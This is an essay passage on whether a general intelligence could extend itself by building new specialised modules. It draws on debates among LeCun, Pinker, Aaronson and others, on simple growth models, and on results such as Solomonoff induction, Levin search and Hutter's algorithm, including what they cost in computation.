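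Proponents of specialisation cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. They also cite ecology, where an organism that gets better at living in one niche often gets worse at living in others. Training one neural network on several tasks can have a similar effect. Tasks with a common structure may help each other, but if they compete for the same capacity, the network can end up worse at them, which researchers call negative transfer. Another example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, whose designers tailored its architecture and training to that one problem. Proponents conclude that tasks as different as protein folding and household chores should be given to separate AIs.

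They also argue that a system with finite energy can't learn infinitely many tasks, because each task's share of the energy would approach zero. This is a good objection to a system that has to prepare for everything in advance, but a module-builder can wait until it needs an ability and use its energy for that one.

Negative transfer is also less of a problem for a system that builds separate modules. Training a single network to write poetry might make it worse at chess, but adding a separate poetry network leaves the chess network unchanged. The system then needs more storage and some way to decide which network to use. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for roughly this kind of system. They say a system that folds both proteins and laundry probably won't match a specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for instance through dedicated submodels, and they note that some large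 models already route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters.

If an SAI existed, most of that argument's conclusion would be true. People write poems, so by definition an SAI could learn to write better ones. People also design AI systems, so an SAI could learn to do that better too, which would put anything that people could ever build within its indirect reach. The definition leaves out only those abilities that humans lack and have no use for, a small exception. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the word "general" applies to such a system.

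But the paper presents SAI as a goal, which doesn't show that anyone can reach it. The paper rejects a single architecture for everything and favours combining specialists into larger systems, with engineers designing the coordination. If human engineers have to build and combine the specialists, they are supplying what the system lacks, as Turing's experimenter did for the child machine. If the SAI can do this work itself, it is a module-builder. The paper is unclear about which it means.

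LeCun seems to hold both halves of this view. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that there can never be a completely general intelligence, but also that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. These claims are consistent if the human domains are a small part of all domains.

LeCun makes what may be his best argument against step 2 in the same conversation. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program they called the General Problem Solver. They thought it could solve any problem they could state as a search, as long as they could check whether a proposed solution was good. LeCun says they hadn't realised that the search would usually take too long. His example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 there are about 60 quadrillion.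 A module-builder could have the same problem with poetry. Even with a perfect test for good poems, it might never find a module design that produces them. Unlike the counting argument, this one applies to abilities that feasible systems do have, since a good design can exist and still be very hard to find.

### Pinker and the idea of a superpower

LeCun accepts that machines could get much more intelligent than people and objects to calling them general. Pinker objects to the idea that there is one quantity, intelligence, for machines to have more of. He debated this in 2022 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published both sides in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*

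The debate turned to IQ because Pinker has long defended IQ testing. People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as repeating a string of digits. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, which accounts for much of the variation in people's scores. The writer Sarah Constantin asked why, if *g* measures something real in humans, a machine couldn't have far more of it.

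Pinker replied that *g* describes differences among people, who all fall within a narrow range, and has little to do with how thinking works. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with more powerful engines often have better sound systems, so one number can summarise both. But an engineer couldn't learn how engines work from the rating, or build a supercar by increasing it. He also pointed out that in the 1970s a few lines of code could beat any human at some parts of an IQ test, but were no help with driving a car or curing cancer.

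Pinker thinks "superintelligence" is like "superpower". Anyone can list Superman's abilities and would recognise him on sight, but no single advanced physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and cold breath. Machines can fly and see with X-rays, but they use a different technology for each. He thinks AI likewise consists of many particular mechanisms, such as search and pattern recognition, and that lumping them together as intelligence doesn't help anyone understand them.

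If he is right, "the ability to design mechanisms" in step 2 may be a label for many unrelated skills, and getting better at some of them needn't improve the others. This is a problem for Tegmark's claim that the ability to design AI is enough to reach every other ability. Module-building could still work, though, because a mind made of a hundred unrelated mechanisms could use some of them to build another. The argument requires those mechanisms to have enough range, whether or not a single number can describe them.

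Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a future device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, as if one "superpower" could provide them all. Aaronson says the sceptic would have been right to warn that each would be hard, since it took a century of work, but wrong to conclude that the idea of the device made no sense.

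The example of the computer works well against Pinker's analogy, because a long list of unrelated abilities turned out to have one mechanism behind it. It gives less support to the argument that a general intelligence could build its own modules, because people still had to write the music player and the calendar that the computer could run.

Aaronson also argued from the order in which language models learned mathematics. Early models failed at simple arithmetic. Later ones mastered it but struggled with multi-step word problems, and by 2022 the best could solve those up to high-school level but not elite competition problems. (Models have since gone well past that.) Human students go through the same stages, and Aaronson thought this would be a bizarre coincidence unless there was such a thing as mathematical ability, which the models were gaining. But the order could also be the same because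 word problems require arithmetic, so any learner will probably master arithmetic first. Even if Aaronson is right about mathematics, a system with a lot of mathematical ability might not be able to use it to get better at anything else.

### Self-driving cars

Pinker warned that people who imagine a machine that surpasses humans at everything forget how hard even one task can be. His example was driving, which has a simple goal and only a few controls. He admitted that he would have expected AI to surpass human drivers already, but in 2022 this still seemed to him "years if not decades away" despite enormous investment. Aaronson thought the best prototypes were already nearly as safe as human drivers, at least as taxis within a city their makers had mapped in detail.

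Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had reached 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October, the company opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

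So "decades" was too pessimistic for taxis, although the number of rides doesn't show whether the cars drive better than people. The cars still work only inside defined areas. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion in late October that enlarged several of these areas within a week. LeCun complained in the Columbia talk that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while no car could yet drive itself everywhere. He said the existing self-driving cars "cheat".

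Pinker's other point about driving has held up better. He said the successes came from engineering aimed specifically at driving, and Waymo has worked on little else. Its engineers found out what the cars couldn't do and built what they needed, so the taxis are an example of people building a module for a machine. They don't show that a general system couldn't do the same, since Waymo never depended on one.

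Pinker also mentioned the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s. He expects that nobody will ever make one, because it would be very difficult and of doubtful benefit, though not impossible. A universal mind might likewise keep some of its gaps because it would never have a good enough reason to build the missing modules, even though it could.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

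Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by another philosopher, Susan Schneider. Schneider thinks AI can become superhuman at some things while remaining much worse than people at others, whereas many people expect it to progress from narrow systems through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. She calls such uneven AIs "savant systems" and counts chatbots among them. Chatbots have absorbed far more text than any person could read but have struggled with tasks as basic as counting, so engineers would have to make them worse in some ways and better in others to match an ordinary human. Her broader term "hyperintelligence" covers both savant systems and superintelligences.

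Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and say that there is no single scale of intelligence to progress along. Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 for proving theorems and 2 for poetry, and another scores 5 for each. If both tasks count equally, the first system is ahead, with an average of 5.5 against 5. If poetry counts twice as much as proof, the first system's average falls to about 4.3 and the second is ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to choose the weights, so they also reject a sharp break between narrow and general intelligence. They hold that every intelligence, including human intelligence, is narrow in some ways and general to some degree.

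Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". Image classifiers, for example, can recognise objects under a huge range of conditions, yet researchers can make them misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This counts against critics who have taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

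They expect this unevenness to continue. An AI system has a different architecture from a brain and learns from different data, so they think it is very unlikely to reproduce every human ability. They say people will probably keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the architectures differ. They consider a hyperintelligence with odd gaps much more likely than a superintelligence without them.

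### Whether the gaps are permanent

This prediction could be correct without any particular gap being permanent. A city can have potholes every day of the year even though its workers fill each one within a month. With *t* for times and *a* for abilities, the two claims are

∀t ∃a: the system lacks a at time t

∃a ∀t: the system lacks a at time t

The claim that a system always lacks some ability or other is weaker than the claim that there is one particular ability it always lacks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give good reasons for the weaker claim, but the module-building argument concludes only that no ability stays out of reach, so contradicting it would take something like the stronger claim. Their own definition of intelligence also allows for learning, since they say that a system doesn't have to succeed at a task on the first try.

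However, a system can repair a gap only after finding it, and strange gaps may be hard to find. The classifier has no way of noticing that a slightly altered picture has fooled it, just as a person looking at the Müller-Lyer figure sees nothing wrong. A person can get the right answer by measuring the lines with a ruler, even though the illusion remains. An AI system could also correct its answers if it had an independent check on its performance, but it is much less obvious what that check would be for poetry.

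Repairs can also cause new faults, as happens in negative transfer. If each repair causes half a new fault on average, a system that starts with 100 faults will need about 200 repairs to clear them. If each repair causes one or more on average, the system may never finish, though it could still fix any particular fault pointed out to it. Such a system would always have odd gaps, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict, but could still acquire any ability it was asked for.

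If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that intelligence has no single scale, a threshold for general intelligence as a whole would be arbitrary, because it would depend on how someone weighted the tasks. The threshold in the simple model of module-building, where each new module leads to at least one more on average, doesn't need an overall score. But that average could differ from one field to another. It might be high for software, where a program can test its own work in seconds, and low for poetry. A system could then cross the threshold for software years before the one for poetry, or never reach the one for poetry.

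## The case that ability widens by degrees

If the threshold for software and the threshold for poetry can lie years apart, there may be no single moment when a mind becomes universal. Some people go further and doubt that any level of ability removes a mind's limits. They accept that minds can extend themselves by building modules, and that a system with no talent for poetry might eventually build a module for it. But they think animals already do a little of this, people do much more, and future machines may do more still.

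### A very low bar

Ruthenis compared general intelligence to computational universality, which a system either has or lacks. In the discussion of that 2023 essay, a critic replied that computational universality is extremely easy to get. Computer scientists have designed universal machines with a single instruction. One such instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, a machine that repeats this step can compute anything a laptop can. Rule 110, which is simpler still, governs a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so the whole rule fits in a table of eight lines. With the right starting row, it can carry out any computation.

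Computational universality is also the last threshold of its type, because no machine can run more programs than one that can run them all. The critic thinks that many animal brains have a similarly general architecture, and that artificial systems have had one for decades. If so, such an architecture can't be what separates people from chimpanzees or present AI from future AI.

The critic then considers other possible thresholds. The critic sees no need to suppose that humans run a special algorithm for learning or planning, since other animals also remember, pursue goals and try out new strategies. The critic agrees that humans have accumulated far more concepts and mental models than any other animal. Language allowed each generation to start with what the last one had learned. But this stock grew piece by piece, and no particular piece made it universal.

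Ruthenis answered that a mind also needs the universal planner, and gave noughts and crosses as an example. Someone who has forgotten the game and hears the rules again can work out, without playing even an imaginary game, that the centre is a good place to start. Four of the eight winning lines pass through it, compared with three through each corner and two through each of the other squares. A learner that relied on trial and error would need many games to find this out.

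The critic replied that such planners already exist in theory, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which plans with every computable model of its surroundings. The approximations of AIXI that computers can run haven't performed well enough to suggest that universal planning is what AI lacks, and AI has gained much more from other changes. Ruthenis answered that general intelligence is the algorithm that systematically comes up with those other changes. The critic thought this credited a simple algorithm with results that come from the details. The scientific method, for example, is a good general strategy, but someone who knows it still may not know how to make a vaccine.

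The two sides disagree less than it seems. Ruthenis thinks the general algorithm is useful only when combined with a complicated model of the world and many habits, and granted that animals might have the same algorithm with less for it to work on. In that case, most of the visible difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist comes from knowledge and habits that accumulate gradually. Another participant in the discussion accepted that there is a threshold but noted that some universal programming languages are so awkward that hardly anyone would want to use them. Humans may likewise be barely over the threshold, which would explain why it takes so many years to train an aeronautical engineer.

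A test for the threshold would help. Ruthenis considered training an AI only on what people knew at some date and checking whether it could make later discoveries. If the gap between that date and the discoveries were short, the AI might succeed just by combining ideas from two distant fields that no single person had mastered. If the gap ran from 1940 to 2020, most humans would fail too, although Ruthenis thinks they have general intelligence. Some gap in between might work, but Ruthenis didn't know how to find it.

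### One algorithm or many

Ruthenis also argued that if a simple general algorithm were useful by itself, programmers would have discovered it last century. The critic pointed out that older AI did produce useful things, including planning programs, proof assistants and algebra software. But each of these needed its own algorithm, and general intelligence may be similar.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that some algorithm works efficiently on real-world problems without being assembled from narrower algorithms. Efficiency matters because even random search will eventually solve any problem with a finite number of possible answers. The ensemble hypothesis is that no such algorithm exists, and that a general mind instead combines many narrow optimisers, procedures that each work well on one kind of problem. Such a mind may make new optimisers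 when it needs them.

The essay tentatively favours the ensemble hypothesis, mostly because human brains look like ensembles. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to recognise faces but still able to tell objects apart, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. This is good evidence that adult brains have specialised parts, but weaker evidence of how those parts developed. A single learning algorithm trained on both faces and furniture might also develop a separate circuit for each. The essay itself guesses that people have some general machinery for planning and for rewiring their own brains.

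A commenter on the essay thought the more important question was whether a mind can make new specialised processes or has to manage with the ones it has. This is also the more important question for module-building. The commenter thinks the answer is a matter of degree, with humans somewhere in the middle. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was meant to include making optimisers on demand. However, the author expects a mind that gets better at making them to learn its next subject faster without improving at the subjects it already knows.

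These views differ on how hard the next module should be to build. Suppose a mind wants 100 abilities. If the compact hypothesis is true, it might need 1,000 days to develop the central algorithm and then 5 days to learn the facts specific to each ability, for a total of 1,500 days. If it has to build a separate optimiser for each ability, and each takes 100 days, it will need 10,000 days. But if it also gets better at building, so that each optimiser takes 3 per cent less time than the one before, the total falls to about 3,200 days and the hundredth takes only 5. How long an ability such as poetry takes would then depend on how many others the mind had already built. By the hundredth, an outside observer would have trouble telling this mind from one with a compact algorithm, even though it never crossed a threshold.

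The essay also argues from the no free lunch theorem, which applies fully only when problems have no structure that a learner can exploit. It suggests that the more structure problems have, the more a single algorithm can do. The commenter doubted this and imagined a landscape in which height represents how good a solution is. A plain with a hundred tall, thin spikes has plenty of structure to exploit, but a searcher has to learn the location of each spike separately. There is less to exploit in one broad hill covered in random bumps, yet a simple rule for finding the hill is about the best anyone can do. The commenter suspects that the real world has simple laws but such varied results that the best approach may be a general way of learning specialised methods.

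### Hanson's toolbox

Robin Hanson suggests how evolution might have produced an ensemble that is good at extending itself. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares brains to the metabolism of single-celled organisms, which use enzymes to turn whatever food is available into the materials they need. The more versatile organisms make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. The extra enzymes take a lot of resources to make, but they provide many ways to get from the same inputs to the same outputs, so random changes are less likely to lead evolution into a dead end. Animals, by contrast, don't carry spare bones in case they need them for something new, and Hanson says that skeletons adapt more slowly as a result.

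Hanson thinks human brains may be general because they have an extra-large toolbox of mental modules and some simple ways to search for useful combinations of them. He notes that people use less of their brains for a task as they get better at it, and that brains can often work around damage. Both facts fit his suggestion, but also fit a brain that builds new circuits through practice. He also thinks that early humans eventually had enough tools, or good enough ones, to copy each other reliably. Cultural evolution could then search for new combinations much faster than genetic evolution could. In his view, this changed how fast human abilities grew without immediately changing what people could do.

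If Hanson is right, the next ability may need only a new combination of tools the mind already has. Doubling the number of tools from 20 to 40 raises the number of possible three-tool combinations from 1,140 to 9,880, so a mind's range could widen faster and faster without any new kind of mechanism. But the mind would also have many more combinations to search through, and no combination will help if an essential tool is missing, as in colour blindness.

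Hanson therefore expects AI to improve fairly continuously as people collect more tools, with occasional jumps when they find an unusually important one. He also expects thresholds for particular jobs, since a job may be impossible to do well until the last necessary tool is available. A system could cross many of these thresholds without becoming universal.

### How a smooth change can produce a jump

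A few ready-made tools could start a chain in which each module helps the mind to build others. In the simple growth model, where each module leads to *r* more on average, a mind that starts with *a* modules ends up with a total of T = a/(1 − r) if *r* is less than 1. (Multiplying the series a + ar + ar² + … by *r* removes its first term, so rT = T − a.) The total changes as follows when *r* rises in equal steps:

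| r | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total modules | 2a | 2.5a | 3.3a | 5a | 10a | no limit |

The step from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half of *a* to the limit, the step from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 5*a*, and the step from 0.9 to 1 removes the limit. In that last step, the mind becomes only slightly better at building. Gradualists could therefore be right that the mind improves by degrees, while threshold theorists could also be right that this improvement eventually removes the limit.

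A mind might also cross the threshold long before anyone noticed. Suppose two minds each start with 10 modules, and *r* is 0.95 for one and 1.05 for the other. After five rounds of building, they have about 53 and 68 modules. After fifty rounds they have about 185 and 2,200, and the first mind will never have more than 200.

The threshold may apply to several fields or minds together, rather than to each one alone. Suppose each software module leads on average to 0.8 more software modules and 0.3 poetry modules, while each poetry module leads to 0.8 more poetry modules and 0.3 software modules. Without help from the other field, each would stop at 5*a*. Together, each module leads to 1.1 others and the growth has no limit. Human help can have the same effect. If a machine has an *r* of 0.75 when it works alone and human engineers add 0.3, their combined *r* of 1.05 is above the threshold.

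A second critic of Ruthenis held a similar view, agreeing that universality is all-or-nothing but expecting minds to reach it through steady trends, without a sudden jump in ability. AI was already helping researchers build better AI, and the critic saw no reason why a new feedback loop inside a single mind should be much stronger. Ruthenis replied that such a mind could improve by thinking, without waiting for experiments, citing programs that predict protein folding better than any hand-designed method. Their success suggests that existing data can contain answers that humans have missed. That supports the reply for protein folding, but other subjects may need new data.

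The growth model leaves out rising difficulty. Suppose a mind starts with 10 modules and an *r* of 1.5, but *r* falls by 10% after each round because the mind builds the easiest modules first. It builds about 15, 20, 25 and 27 new modules in the first four rounds, then fewer each time, and ends up with just under 200, almost the same total as the mind whose *r* was always 0.95. Any steady percentage fall in *r*, however slow, will eventually stop the growth. To keep growing indefinitely, the mind would need some of its new modules to make building easier by enough to offset the rising difficulty.

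Resources could also run out. If there is enough memory and energy for only 500 modules, a mind with an *r* of 1.05 will reach that number in about 25 rounds and a mind with an *r* of 2 will reach it in 5. Both then stop unless they can get more memory and energy. Luck matters too, because *r* is only an average. If further modules turn up randomly and independently, a mind with one module and an *r* of 1.1 has about an 82 per cent chance of getting stuck even though it is above the threshold. If it starts with ten modules, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. A large initial toolbox like Hanson's would make a mind much less likely to get stuck early.

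### No bright line

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that general intelligence has no sharp boundary and that AI already has it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They think people can still recognise clear cases. Humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't, just as some people are clearly tall although no exact height makes a person tall.

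Chen and colleagues group their evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues say the leading language models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026.

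The main objection is that good performance doesn't establish intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, imagines a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to everything an interrogator could type. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters, so nobody could build such a table. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't affect his point that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers.

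Chen and colleagues say that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. Maudlin answers that people already know that other humans have human brains, and that this is relevant evidence. He compares this to shopping for apples, where a glance is normally enough to identify one, but not if the shopper knows that someone has been making convincing fakes.

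The look-up table shows why the tiers can't settle whether a system can build its own modules. It has every ability the tiers test from the beginning, but it cannot gain any others. A system could therefore do very well on tests of its current abilities yet be unable to extend itself. Language models are not look-up tables, but a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* makes the related criticism that they only interpolate, or fill in the gaps between examples they have seen. Another commenter replies that interpolation is hard even to define for data with very many dimensions, where almost any new input lies outside the range of the examples.

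Suppose a learner has seen ten random examples and receives an eleventh from the same source. On any one measurement, the new example has a 9 in 11 chance of falling between the lowest and highest values so far. If each example has 100 independent measurements, the chance that the new one falls within the range on all of them is about 2 in a billion. Real data have more structure than this, but a system that handles new inputs well may still be doing more than the word "interpolate" suggests.

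Some other objections concern definitions. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. Chen and colleagues also set aside LeCun's view that even humans lack general intelligence, so their argument won't persuade him.

To the objection that language models need far more data than children do, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true, but learning speed matters for module-building. If both players kept learning new skills at the same rates for fifty years, the slower learner would master five and the faster fifty.

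## What the theory of computation and learning guarantees, and at what cost

The best-known results about universal machines leave out how long a learner takes. Mathematicians have proved that one machine can run every program, that one method of prediction can pick up every pattern a program could produce, and that one algorithm can solve any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best algorithm for that problem. This last algorithm in effect builds a new module for each problem, but it doesn't settle step 2 of the module-building argument, because the proofs put no limit on how much computation the machine may use, and the amounts are enormous.

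### Running any program

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing set out to define what a person can calculate by following rules. He imagined a machine with a paper tape divided into squares, a finite number of internal states and a table of rules. The machine reads one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on the square determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next.

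Turing then showed how to convert any such table into a number. The table for a machine that prints 010101… forever has four lines and becomes the 47-digit number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. He also designed a single machine that can read another machine's description from its tape and print whatever that machine would print.

The rule-following clerk Turing described could do this machine's work with pencil and paper, without understanding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, logicians call a method "effective" only if a person could carry it out without insight or ingenuity. One example is the truth table, which tests whether a logical formula is true in every case. Most people could write out the 32 rows for a formula with 5 variables in a few minutes, but a formula with 60 variables needs 2^60 rows, which would take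 about 37 billion years at one row a second. A person can therefore have a complete method for solving a problem but not enough time to carry it out.

Turing proved facts about his machines, but the claim that they cover every method a person could carry out by rote is an unproven thesis. It is well supported, because every attempt to define such methods has picked out the same set of functions. The thesis concerns people following rules, so it leaves open whether everything a brain does is computation. Step 1 of the module-building argument therefore still rests mainly on the fact that brains are physical. If a computer can simulate the relevant physics, Turing's result implies that the missing mechanism could be a program and would not need a new kind of hardware. Deutsch and Hassabis both rely on Turing's result in roughly this way.

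In the same paper, Turing proved that no machine can tell, for every description, whether the machine it describes will keep printing digits or get stuck. A mind therefore has no general way to tell from a new module's code whether it will work. It can test the module, or it can build only modules simple enough to prove things about.

### Predicting any pattern

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict the next symbol in any sequence. The predictor considers every program whose output begins with the data so far. It gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a symbol is the share of the total weight held by the programs that predict it. Suppose only three programs fit the data. One has 10 bits and predicts a 1, while the others have 12 and 13 bits and predict a 0. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so the probability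 of a 1 is 8/11, or about 73 per cent.

Hall describes Solomonoff induction as provably complete, meaning that it finds any regularity in the data. This is easy to show when a K-bit program generates the sequence without randomness. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and keeps it, because its predictions are always right. Each wrong guess by the predictor eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−K), so the predictor makes at most K wrong guesses (100 for a 100-bit program), however long the sequence is.

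No computer can carry out this method in full, because some programs run forever without printing another symbol and there is no general way to find out which ones. Hall points out that a predictor can be complete only if no computer can run it. Otherwise, a programmer could write a second program that runs the predictor and prints the opposite of each guess. The resulting sequence would follow a rule, yet the predictor would get every symbol wrong.

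A similar trick works against any mind that runs on a computer. An opponent with an exact copy of the mind could beat it in every round of a game of guessing heads or tails. If the mind tossed a coin to choose its moves, it would still win only about half the time. A third player who also had a copy could predict the opponent perfectly and win every round. The mind can't acquire this ability, whatever modules it adds, as long as the opponent's copy adds them too. So no computer is strictly universal, even if universality covers only abilities that a feasible system could have. A defender of universality can reasonably exclude tasks that consist of outguessing a copy of oneself, since they have little to do with most things people want a mind to do.

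Hall finds Solomonoff's result encouraging. There appears to be no barrier to better and better approximations of the ideal predictor, and he thinks this rules out a theorem that learning machines cannot improve past some fixed level. He may be right about the theorem. But one obvious approximation is to run every program of up to L bits for a limited time. Adding one bit to L doubles the number of programs, so a machine could keep improving this way forever and still make little progress.

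### Searching for a program

Most modules have to do something other than predict. In 1973, Leonid Levin published a search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It works in rounds. In a round with a budget of 1,024 steps, each 3-bit program gets an eighth of the budget, or 128 steps, and each 10-bit program gets one step. A checker tests whatever the programs print. If nothing passes, the budget doubles and the next round begins. (In a suitable code, no program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the shares from adding up to more than the budget.)

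Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the pseudocode and works out the running time. If a program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check, Levin search takes roughly

2^L · t

steps. Nobody has to know the program in advance. The factor 2^L also stays the same however large the number to be factored, and computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. In that sense Levin search is as fast as the best possible algorithm. But the factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit one.

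*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) presents an algorithm that avoids multiplying the program's running time by such a factor and also handles problems whose answers are slow to check. The algorithm starts with a formal specification of the problem, which can be a program that solves it very slowly. It then runs three processes side by side.

The first process gets 10 per cent of the computing time and works through all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program p always gives the answer the specification requires and never takes longer than a stated time limit, t_p(x), on an input x. Whenever it finds one, it adds p to a list. The second process, also with 10 per cent, calculates the listed programs' time limits for the current input and picks the program with the lowest. The third gets the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the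 best program found so far for one step, then starts again with whichever program is best by then and runs it for two steps, then four, then eight, and so on. The algorithm stops when a program finishes within its allotted steps.

For every program p that has such a proof, Hutter shows that the total time T(x) satisfies

T(x) ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · s_p(x) + c_p

where s_p(x) is the time it takes to calculate the limit t_p(x), and d_p and c_p are constants that don't depend on the input. The 5 comes from the third process. Restarting with doubled run lengths can waste up to a factor of 4, and the process has only 80 per cent of the computer, and 4 divided by 0.8 is 5.

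Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The ordinary method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one takes a constant times n^2.81. If a method exists that takes only about n² log n steps, and it can be proved to work, then Hutter's algorithm takes at most about 5 times as many steps on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered that method.

This is probably as close as anyone has come to proving step 2. The algorithm finds and runs a suitable program for each problem, and no human has to understand how the program works. If the same problem comes up again, the first process can continue where it stopped, much as a mind would keep a module it had built, so the machine incurs the overhead c_p only once.

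But c_p is enormous even for short proofs. Hutter estimates it as 40 · 2^(l+1) times a term that grows with l², where l is the length of the proof in bits. A 1,000-bit proof would fit into about 125 characters of text, much shorter than most interesting proofs, yet its c_p is more than 10^302 steps even without the l² term. The factor of 5 therefore describes the algorithm's speed well only on inputs so large that 10^302 steps hardly matter. Chedid proposes a version in which the only slowdown is a factor of about l², but the analysis assumes that the search ends within the fast program's own time limit. The search can't finish writing down an l-bit proof until its budget exceeds 2^l steps, so the number of steps still grows exponentially with l.

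The algorithm also depends on a formal specification of the problem. Hutter says that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all". Matrix multiplication can be specified in one line, but nobody has written a formal specification of a good poem. Even for well-specified problems, the algorithm skips any program that works but can't be proved to work.

### What the search costs

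Blind search quickly becomes hopeless as the program sought gets longer. Finding a program of L bits takes about 2^L tests. Suppose each test takes a million steps and the computer performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of a very large supercomputer.

| Bits to find | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 millisecond | 1 second | 19 minutes | 13 days | 37 years | 38,000 years | 40 billion years |

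Better hardware helps only a little, because a computer a thousand times as fast can find programs only about 10 bits longer in the same time. Even a 100-bit program is short. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) mentions a design for a nearly state-of-the-art image-recognition network that fits into 280 characters of code. Even if each character carried only one bit, finding that code by blind search would take 2^280 tests, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. And the code is that short only because it uses PyTorch, a large library that other programmers had already written.

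Solomonoff proposed in 1985 that machines, like people, should use their past work when solving new problems. He thought a machine could assemble a new program largely from calls to programs that had solved earlier problems. If existing modules supply 70 bits of a 100-bit program, the search only has to find the other 30. That takes about a millisecond, compared with 40 billion years for an equally fast machine that has to find all 100. Both machines are universal, but the programs each can find in a practical amount of time depend on the modules it already has.

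The choice of programming language matters for the same reason. Someone counting upwards through Turing's numbers would pass more than 10^46 of them before reaching the machine that prints 010101…, while a modern language needs only a few characters for that program. Theorists often treat the difference between two languages as a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert one into the other. But if the translator is 100 bits long, a search that takes a millisecond in one language may take longer than the age of the universe in the other.

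As with Hanson's toolbox, though, more modules also mean more combinations to search through. With 1,024 modules to choose from, each call takes 10 bits to specify, so a program of three calls takes 30 bits. With about a million modules, each call takes 20 bits and the same program takes 60, which lengthens the search for it from a millisecond to 13 days. The machine can give shorter codes to the modules it uses most, but it then has to give longer codes to others. However it assigns them, fewer than 2^30 programs can be shorter than 30 bits. A mind whose modules all came from engineering might find the next engineering module with very little searching, but need more searching to find one for poetry than if it had no library.

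These figures assume that a test shows only whether a program works. A combination lock with ten dials has 10 billion settings, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 100 tries are enough. Building a 100-bit program in four useful stages of 25 bits would likewise take about a tenth of a millisecond, if the builder could recognise each stage as progress. Engineers can train neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, far too many to set by blind search, because they can use each error to work out which way to adjust every number. Informative feedback can therefore make up for a lack of existing modules, but only if the builder has a source of it.

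In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In the first, a system searches for a better program by brute force. Theory guarantees that this search finds a better program if one exists, but Yampolskiy considers it impossible in practice. In the second, a system has enough scientific competence to design and test its own replacement. This is what people usually mean by a machine building its own modules. None of the guarantees above applies to this second kind, and Yampolskiy calls it an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

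### No free lunch

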